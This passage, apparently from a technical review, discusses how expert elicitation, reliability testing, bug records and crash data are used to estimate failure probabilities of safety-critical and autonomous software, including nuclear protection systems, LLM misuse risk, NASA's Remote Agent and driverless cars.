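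The mean probability of failure on demand was about 0.0006 for the first system, which controls an experimental loop in a test reactor in Idaho, and about 0.00095 for the second, a prototype of a Korean protection system. The medians were much lower, at roughly 0.000009 and 0.000019, because a small chance that the software is very bad raises the mean a lot. Quoting the mean instead of the median makes the Idaho system sound 67 times as likely to fail. The standard deviation printed beside the Idaho figures, 0.000018, must be a mistake, since a mean and a median cannot differ by more than one standard deviation.

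The experts had limited influence on these results because the researchers asked them to estimate defects, but not how likely a defect is to cause a failure. To estimate that likelihood, the researchers derived a typical failure probability from operating records of digital safety systems and divided it by the number of defects their own model predicted for a typical program. The records contained one failure in about 4,957 demands, but the main statistical analysis left out that failure because it occurred in a type of equipment whose number of demands was unknown.

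As a result, a shared error in the defect rates largely cancels out. If every expert had given rates twice as high, the model would have predicted twice as many defects, each half as likely to cause a failure. The model predicted about 5.3 remaining defects for a typical program and 6.0 for the Idaho system, so the Idaho estimate is essentially the average from the records, raised slightly. The experts mainly contributed a judgement of how each system compares with a typical one, and in the third round only one person judged each system. The person who scored the Idaho system was one of its users, not one of its developers.

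The NRC report calls it "inappropriate" to use these results in regulatory decisions, because the researchers knew too little about the two systems and had too little data. It presents the work as a feasibility test of the method. The Korean software's size was uncertain, between 42 and 120 function points, and that alone changed the estimated number of remaining defects from about 7 to about 30.

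Later researchers have kept looking for methods that need less data. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) uses BAHAMAS, a method that gives a rough estimate even when test data are very limited. For a protection system with four divisions, it put the probability of a software failure at about 0.00016 for a single processor and 0.0000085 for the processors in all four divisions together. If the four failures were independent, the chance of all of them happening together would be less than one in a thousand trillion. The estimate for all four divisions is billions of times higher because it allows for a common cause, such as the same fault in every copy of the software.

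All this software is simple compared with autonomous software. A protection program compares measurements with limits and counts votes, and engineers can say exactly when it should act. Experts' estimates of defect rates still differed by a factor of more than 300. Before making estimates for a planner that produces a new schedule each time, experts would have to agree on what counts as a demand and what counts as a failure.

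### Elicited risks from AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to use these procedures for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. AI-assisted cyberattacks are among the best-developed areas of this work, according to *Scalable Delphi*. The risk there is that criminals use an AI system effectively, whereas the nuclear researchers worried about software failing by itself.

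*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used the IDEA procedure with cybersecurity experts. The experts saw the hardest task that an imaginary LLM could solve in Cybench, a set of security exercises, and were asked how likely a cybercrime group with access to that LLM would be to successfully develop and deploy malware. This question is much more specific than asking how dangerous AI is, and it connects the answers to public test scores. The estimated probability is harder to check because criminals do not report their failed attempts.

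*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole attack scenarios, with experts estimating each factor separately. It cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for relying on expert elicitation. It also uses a second panel of experts simulated by LLMs.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares panels of simulated and human experts for a ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. But the simulated estimates varied less from one another than real experts' do, and some were inconsistent. An LLM that can solve a harder task should help an attacker at least as much as one that can solve only an easier task, but the simulated experts sometimes estimated that it would help less. The human experts' estimates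 always rose with task difficulty.

That consistency check would also work for autonomy software, since it doesn't require knowing the true probability. An engineer who thinks a planner fails more often in clear weather than in all weathers combined has made a mistake, whatever the real rates are. Passing the check proves little, because consistent estimates can all be a hundred times too low. Simulated experts that agree closely with human experts will also be wrong if the humans are wrong.

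Simulated experts are attractive because real ones are hard to find. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that experts are scarce, that few people know both a risk domain and AI development, and that elicitation is expensive. They considered simulated experts promising but wanted them to go through a structured process like the one used with human experts.

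### How well experts have forecast AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than failure probabilities, because the outcomes are known within months or years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting. In November and December 2025, it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of these problems.

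The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and pointed to earlier research in which experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks. The forecast was off by years, but the difference was only a few problems. According to a comment under the post, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33 percent is five problems and the forecast of 14 percent is about two.

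Half of all true answers should fall above a well-calibrated median forecast, so a single answer above the median is not a mistake in itself. If the four benchmarks were independent, the chance that all four scores would exceed such a median is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. But faster progress in AI raises all four scores together. As with dependent seed questions, this makes four misses in the same direction weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent misses would be.

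Another group of forecasters did better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found that the median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two others. The exception was Cybench, where progress exceeded the forecast by 20 percentage points. Whether there is a bias, and how large it is, therefore seems to depend on the benchmark and on who is forecasting.

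The panel also shows how wording can make a percentage look like a risk estimate when it measures something else. One report on the panel originally presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute changed the text after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

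These records have limited relevance to failure probabilities. Experts who underestimate how quickly AI improves could just as well overestimate as underestimate how often it fails, because more capable software may fail less. Underestimating progress matters more directly when the risk depends on what AI can do, as with malware. A panel may correctly judge how dangerous an AI system with a given Cybench score would be, but policymakers who rely on forecasts may still expect that score years too late.

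The panel has an advantage over a single survey because it keeps asking questions whose answers will become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage at the time of the survey. The medians are so close that expertise apparently made little difference on this question. Once the answers are known, such questions can serve as seed questions.

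### Rare failures and common seed questions

People become well calibrated when they find out how often they were wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain knows the outcome the next day. An engineer who thinks a system fails once in 100,000 demands may never find out. The system would handle 1,000 demands without a failure 99 percent of the time if the estimate were right, and about 90 percent of the time if the true probability were ten times higher. Years of failure-free operation can therefore make an engineer more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

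Seed questions are supposed to reveal this overconfidence, but organisers can only ask about things with known answers, and these are mostly common events. An expert may be excellent at estimating how many faults a month of testing will find, yet be unable to judge the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. In aviation, that difference separates the acceptable probability of a major failure from that of a hazardous one. The calibration score is also weakest at the extremes. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have, on average, one true answer fall outside their 5% to 95% range, which is far too few to show how well they judge very unlikely events.

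Organisers could choose seed questions whose answers are small probabilities taken from large collections of records, such as how often a certain flight computer restarts in orbit or how often reactor protection systems have failed in thousands of demands. This would at least test whether experts can estimate orders of magnitude. But hardware often fails through wear, which happens to many copies in much the same way, while software fails when a particular situation triggers a design fault, so experts who judge hardware failures well may not judge software failures well. Few suitable collections of records exist, so the questions would probably come from the same ones and be strongly dependent.

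Another option is to break the rare event into more common ones, as the NRC's researchers did when they asked experts about defects and used operating records for the failures. A car may hit a pedestrian if someone steps into the road and both the camera and the radar miss the person. Engineers have seen many people step into roads and many missed detections in test data, so they can answer questions about these from experience. The organisers can check some of the answers and revise the resulting estimate as test results come in.

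Experts can underestimate how often components fail together if they simply multiply the individual failure probabilities. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. An expert who treats the misses as independent will conclude that both sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also make the radar miss, such as very heavy rain, the true figure is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Seed questions about either sensor alone would not reveal the mistake, because the expert's estimates for each are correct. The organisers would have to ask how often the two fail together.

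## Expert opinion compared with tests, bug records and crash data

Experts rarely learn whether their estimates of very unlikely failures were right. An alternative is to count the software's failures in tests, developers' bug records or road crashes. These counts can confirm or contradict some of what experts say, but for the rarest failures they are usually zero, and what a zero means depends on what the expert believed beforehand.

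### How long a test has to run

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program with a rate of λ would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

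e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ.

The table applies this rule to the FAA's highest acceptable probabilities for each class of failure.

| Class of failure | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running nonstop | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
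| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

By running 1,000 copies of the program at once, engineers could check an expert's estimate for a major failure in about two weeks, but checking an estimate for a catastrophic failure would take longer than a lifetime. If the program fails once during the test, the required time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again.

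Two 1993 papers made this limit widely known. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that failure-free testing alone cannot give enough confidence in such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

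Butler and Finelli also examined several ways around the problem, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as testers find and fix bugs. They applied one to an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. For software that handles ten inputs a second, their target allows about three failures in a million billion inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

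Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. Engineers can multiply the versions' small failure probabilities only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can test that assumption at the level required. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers would need over 1,000 years of testing for a reasonable chance of seeing it.

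Testing faster than real time helps more, but mainly with software that acts rarely, and not with software that steers a vehicle many times a second. For a planner that makes one plan every two weeks, a failure rate of one in 10 million hours is about one failure in 30,000 plans, so a tester needs about 90,000 correct plans in a row. One computer could produce those in about two months at a minute per plan. The simulated requests would have to resemble those on a real mission, and a person or program would have to judge every plan, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the software.

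### Why the conclusion still depends on the expert

Bayes' theorem lets an engineer combine a test result with a prior, which is the engineer's belief before the test. For example, a new control program might be either good, failing once in a billion hours, or poor, failing once in 100,000. An optimist is 95 percent sure it is good, and a sceptic is 50 percent sure. Each failure-free hour raises both people's odds that the program is good by the same factor, because a good program is slightly more likely than a poor one to run for an hour without failing.

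| Failure-free hours | Optimist's confidence that the program is good | Sceptic's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 73.1% |
| 300,000 | 99.7% | 95.3% |

After 10,000 hours of testing, which is more than a year nonstop, the two still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. They come close to agreeing after 300,000 hours, but only because the poor program fails so often. If it failed once in 10 million hours, which is still far too often for a catastrophic failure, they would need 30 million hours of testing.

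An expert who uses a "neutral" prior still influences the result, because there is more than one such prior to choose from. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, compares a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, with Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero. The choice matters a great deal when no failures have been observed. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death under the flat prior and about 176 million under Jeffreys' prior.

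Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid such arbitrary choices. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that safety claims are rarely certain, so expert judgement will continue to play a part. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a reactor's protection program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the chance that the program fails every time. A cautious regulator would then have to put the chance of failure on the next demand at 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the claimed rate. A few successful tests would rule out this worst case, so a cautious estimate improves quickly at first.

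In the full method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the software meets a certain goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. In their example, a company aims to make its car 100 times safer than human drivers and has some confidence θ, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. It wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The least favourable prior allows for only two cars, one that just meets the company's goal and one that is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The second is the unsafe car that a road test is least likely to expose. The number of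 death-free miles needed is then

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε),

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the company's goal, a hundredth of p. With θ at 90 percent, the company needs 69 million miles. With θ at 10 percent, it needs 476 million. The classical rule of 3/λ gives 275 million, which is almost exactly what the formula gives for an assessor who is 50 percent confident. An assessor who is already 95 percent confident needs no miles at all.

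The method is therefore conservative only if the expert's stated confidence, θ, is not too high. Most experts tested with seed questions have been badly calibrated. If engineers who say "90 percent" are right only 60 percent of the time, the company should drive about 235 million miles, and stopping at 69 million would greatly overstate what it knew. The evidence for θ, such as simulations or checks on a simple backup system that stops the car, deserves as much scrutiny as the mileage data.

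Zhao and colleagues' method requires far more driving if deaths occur during the test. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, even with θ at 90 percent, while the classical calculation requires about 5 billion. No amount of death-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the original goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about any higher level of safety.

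Assessors can also misuse the method. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for assessors who state how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. They stress that the least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another. An assessor who reuses a prior for a different claim can therefore be too optimistic without noticing. They also point to earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the results, a problem that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats in detail. If a car drives the same streets every day, its miles may well not be independent, because they are so similar.

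For very rare failures, the conclusion drawn from testing depends partly on expert opinion, so the two cannot be compared as independent evidence.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use, but in the well-documented case of Remote Agent's flight on Deep Space One, it did not.

About two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker Spin on the core of the executive, the part of Remote Agent that carries out plans. Turning the program into a model small enough to check took about six weeks of work, and checking it took less than a week. The researchers found five concurrency bugs, which are faults in how parts of a program coordinate when they run at the same time. According to Pecheur, the executive's developers considered four of them important and thought ordinary testing would not have found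 them.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. A few hours later, controllers had to stop it because two tasks in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The deadlock could occur only if the tasks ran in a particular, very unlikely order, which had never come up in a year of testing. Controllers restarted Remote Agent two days later, and it achieved all its objectives.

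The Ames researchers then investigated whether model checking could have caught the bug. Over a weekend, one group picked out suspicious sections of code and another modelled them. They needed three hours to write a two-page program that reproduced the deadlock. The bug was identical to one of the five from two years earlier, but it was in a part of the executive that the first team had not checked.

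The developers were right in this case, since testing missed a bug of a kind they expected it to miss. The weekend experiment is weaker evidence for model checking than it looks, because the researchers already knew something had gone wrong in the executive. A team checking the whole program before launch would have had no such hint and would have needed much longer to build the models.

The case also shows that a failure-free test can mislead. Suppose the testers had run the executive for 2,000 hours without a deadlock. By the rule of 3/λ, they could have claimed with 95 percent confidence that it deadlocks less than once in about 670 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first five hours of flight would have been under 1 percent. The testers may have been very unlucky, but more likely the tasks ran with different timing on the spacecraft than in the tests.

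Respondents to NASA's 2019 survey rated non-deterministic algorithms a much smaller difficulty than complexity or an uncertain environment. Remote Agent's non-deterministic failure does not necessarily contradict that rating, because the software could have deadlocked due to when its tasks ran even if its algorithms were entirely predictable. A respondent with the same problem might have classed it as complexity, or might not have known about it.

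### Bug records

Researchers have gone through the records of whole projects to find out what usually goes wrong, which a single bug cannot show, however well documented it is. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues summarise most of the studies in the table, including one of their own.

| Software | Bugs studied | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy Operating System, for drones | 772, in 26 components | Whether autonomous components had more bugs than others |
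| Apollo and Autoware, for self-driving cars | 499 | Root causes, symptoms and affected components |
| OpenPilot, for driver assistance | 235 | Five categories of bug |
| PX4 and ArduPilot, for drones and other vehicles | 569, of which 168 were specific to drones | Eight categories of root cause for the 168 |
| PX4 and ArduPilot, another study | 277 | Root causes, symptoms, location and whether the bug could be reproduced |

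The Autonomy Operating System study comes closest to testing what the experts say. Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues write that NASA wants the software to let drones fly safely among other aircraft, eventually without a ground crew and in direct contact with air traffic control. The software's autonomous components had significantly more bug fixes per thousand lines of code than its other components, and developers changed them more often. A small number of components and files contained most of the bugs.

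This agrees with the widespread opinion that autonomy software is harder to get right, but it does not show why. Developers may have changed the autonomous components more because those were newer, and each change could introduce a bug. They may also have tested those components more thoroughly and so found a larger share of their bugs. The study covers only one system, and Johann Schumann, who helped write both NASA questionnaires, also helped build that system and count its bugs.

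In the first PX4 and ArduPilot study, about 30 percent of the bugs (168 of 569) were specific to drones. The rest were the kind that any large program might have. In NASA's 2019 survey, 28 percent of respondents said their projects had found bugs specific to autonomy. These percentages cannot be compared, because the first is a share of bugs and the second is a share of respondents.

How researchers select bugs can change the results. *Avis* (2021) started with 394 bugs that developers had reported and resolved in ArduPilot and PX4 between 2016 and 2019. It excluded 29 that concerned development tools and 150 that were duplicates, false alarms, irrelevant, or too vague to understand or reproduce, which left 215. Timing faults like Remote Agent's are often hard to reproduce, so this kind of selection probably removes a larger share of them than of other bugs. The studies of PX4 and ArduPilot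 also draw on the same public records, so a finding that appears in all of them may come from the same bugs.

*Avis* sorts root causes into four groups: faulty logic, misuse of memory, failure to handle a broken sensor, and everything else, including concurrency. These are faults in a program, while the experts described what makes their work hard, so the two lists only partly overlap.

| What experts say | What bug records contain | Comparison |
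|---|---|---|
| System complexity is the greatest difficulty | Causes such as faulty logic, with no category for complexity | Not directly comparable |
| An uncertain environment comes second | Sensor bugs, and bugs that appear only under special settings | Partly comparable |
| Non-deterministic algorithms matter less | Concurrency bugs within "other", and few bugs that nobody could repeat | Not comparable, because the records are incomplete |
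| Vague requirements make checking hard | Code that departs from what somebody intended, usually without the requirement | Not comparable |

Researchers could check the experts' ranking against bug records by measuring complexity, for example by counting each component's connections to other components. If bugs were concentrated in the most connected components, that would support the ranking. Bugs in the Autonomy Operating System are unevenly spread, which fits this idea, but a few files could also contain most of the bugs because they contain most of the code.

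Organisers of elicitations need more seed questions about software faults, and a public collection of bugs could help supply them. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) describes 221 bugs in software for the Robot Operating System, whose users Caldas and colleagues surveyed. Researchers could show experts some of these bugs, ask which ones testing would catch, and compare the answers with actual tests.

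Bug records include only bugs that somebody has found. In October 2026, *Mission (Im)Possible* reported 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, years after researchers began studying bugs in both. An AI system read the code and proposed 428 possible flaws. The researchers set aside 235 because testing them required particular hardware, such as a camera mount or a winch. They tested the other 193 and checked the results by hand, which left 107 confirmed reports. If the same proportion of the untested 235 are real, there are about 130 more, though flaws in hardware code may be easier or harder to guess.

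Many of these flaws fit what experts say about complexity. Some are complex inconsistencies between modules, where two parts of the program record the vehicle's state differently. Others are failures to check incoming data properly, and eight involve safeguards that the software does not apply correctly, such as the boundary a drone must not cross. Attackers often exploit poorly checked inputs, yet security was the property that NASA's respondents checked least often. On security, the experts' priorities seem not to match the observed flaws, although *Mission (Im)Possible* does not show that anyone has exploited the flaws.

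The biggest gap in bug records is severity in use. Researchers can record symptoms, which in *Avis* range from no visible effect through jerky flight to a crash or a drone that flies away. But a bug that makes a drone fly away counts as one bug whether it occurs every week or once in ten years. A risk estimate would need the hours flown with the faulty version and the number of people underneath, and developers of open-source software usually know neither. Open-source code may also differ greatly from the code used by companies with driverless fleets, which outsiders cannot inspect.

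### Crash data

Crash data record harm, which bug records lack. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues mention two accidents that are consistent with the experts' worry about uncertain surroundings. In one, an autonomous car mistook a white truck for a cloud. In the other, which was fatal, a car overlooked pedestrians on the road. A list of accidents shows what can happen, but calculating how often it happens also requires the number of miles driven.

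By 2020, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about 0.2 fatal accidents over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 80 percent chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, and a fleet five times as dangerous would have a 34 percent chance. The absence of deaths over 20 million miles is therefore very weak evidence about a fleet's fatality rate, and a single death would not be strong evidence that the fleet is dangerous.

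Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. Suppose human drivers have two crashes of a certain kind per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 20 such crashes in 20 million miles, where human drivers would be expected to have 40. The fleet's rate is half the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 77 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Concluding that the fleet also causes fewer deaths, however, requires assuming that minor and fatal crashes fall together. That is plausible for a human driver who becomes more careful, but it may not hold for software that avoids many small collisions because it never gets distracted, yet occasionally fails to recognise a truck. Experts again have to judge whether to make the assumption.

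The choice of human drivers for the comparison matters as much as the number of miles. A driverless taxi that works only in a city should have more crashes per mile than the national average, which includes a lot of motorway driving, so comparing the two makes the taxi look worse than it is. If the company keeps its cars off the road in snow when people still drive, the comparison makes the taxi look better than it is. People also fail to report many minor crashes, while a company may record even the slightest ones. If human drivers reported only 60 percent of their crashes, the 40 crashes in the example would really be 67, and the fleet's rate would be 30 percent of the human rate instead of 50. A fair comparison uses the same streets, the same conditions and the same definition of a crash.

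Companies also keep changing the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a company would need to drive after releasing a new version if it had already driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for its claim in their earlier example. If its engineers are certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, all the old miles count. If they are 99 percent confident, the company needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80 percent confident, it needs another 170 million. The same figures apply when a company moves to a new city. A crash rate that combines years of updates is therefore a reliable measure of the current software only to the extent that engineers are right about the effect of each update.

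Before companies remove the safety driver, they can count disengagements, the occasions when a human takes over from the software. These are much more frequent than crashes, so a trend soon appears. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning but not for safety claims. Fewer disengagements may result from better software, but also from easier roads or from drivers who have come to trust the car and wait longer before taking over.

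Crash data could test at least one opinion from the surveys. The experts whom Tennant and colleagues questioned disagreed about whether driverless vehicles would cope with pedestrians crossing the road. Researchers would have to compare pedestrian injuries per mile for driverless and human-driven cars on the same streets. A fleet's total crash rate would not be enough, because a large fall in collisions between cars could hide a rise in collisions with pedestrians. Even a low rate of pedestrian injuries would not show whether the cars can predict what pedestrians will do or simply drive slowly around them.

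The answers to NASA's 2019 questionnaire cannot be compared with robotaxi crash data. Few of the respondents worked on cars, and the published results do not show what those few said about difficulty or severity. Many of the others worked on spacecraft, which have no equivalent to a fleet of cars driving millions of miles.

Crash data also exclude undeployed systems. Companies normally put a vehicle on the road only once their engineers consider it safe enough, so the data can show that engineers were wrong to approve a system but not that they were wrong to hold one back.
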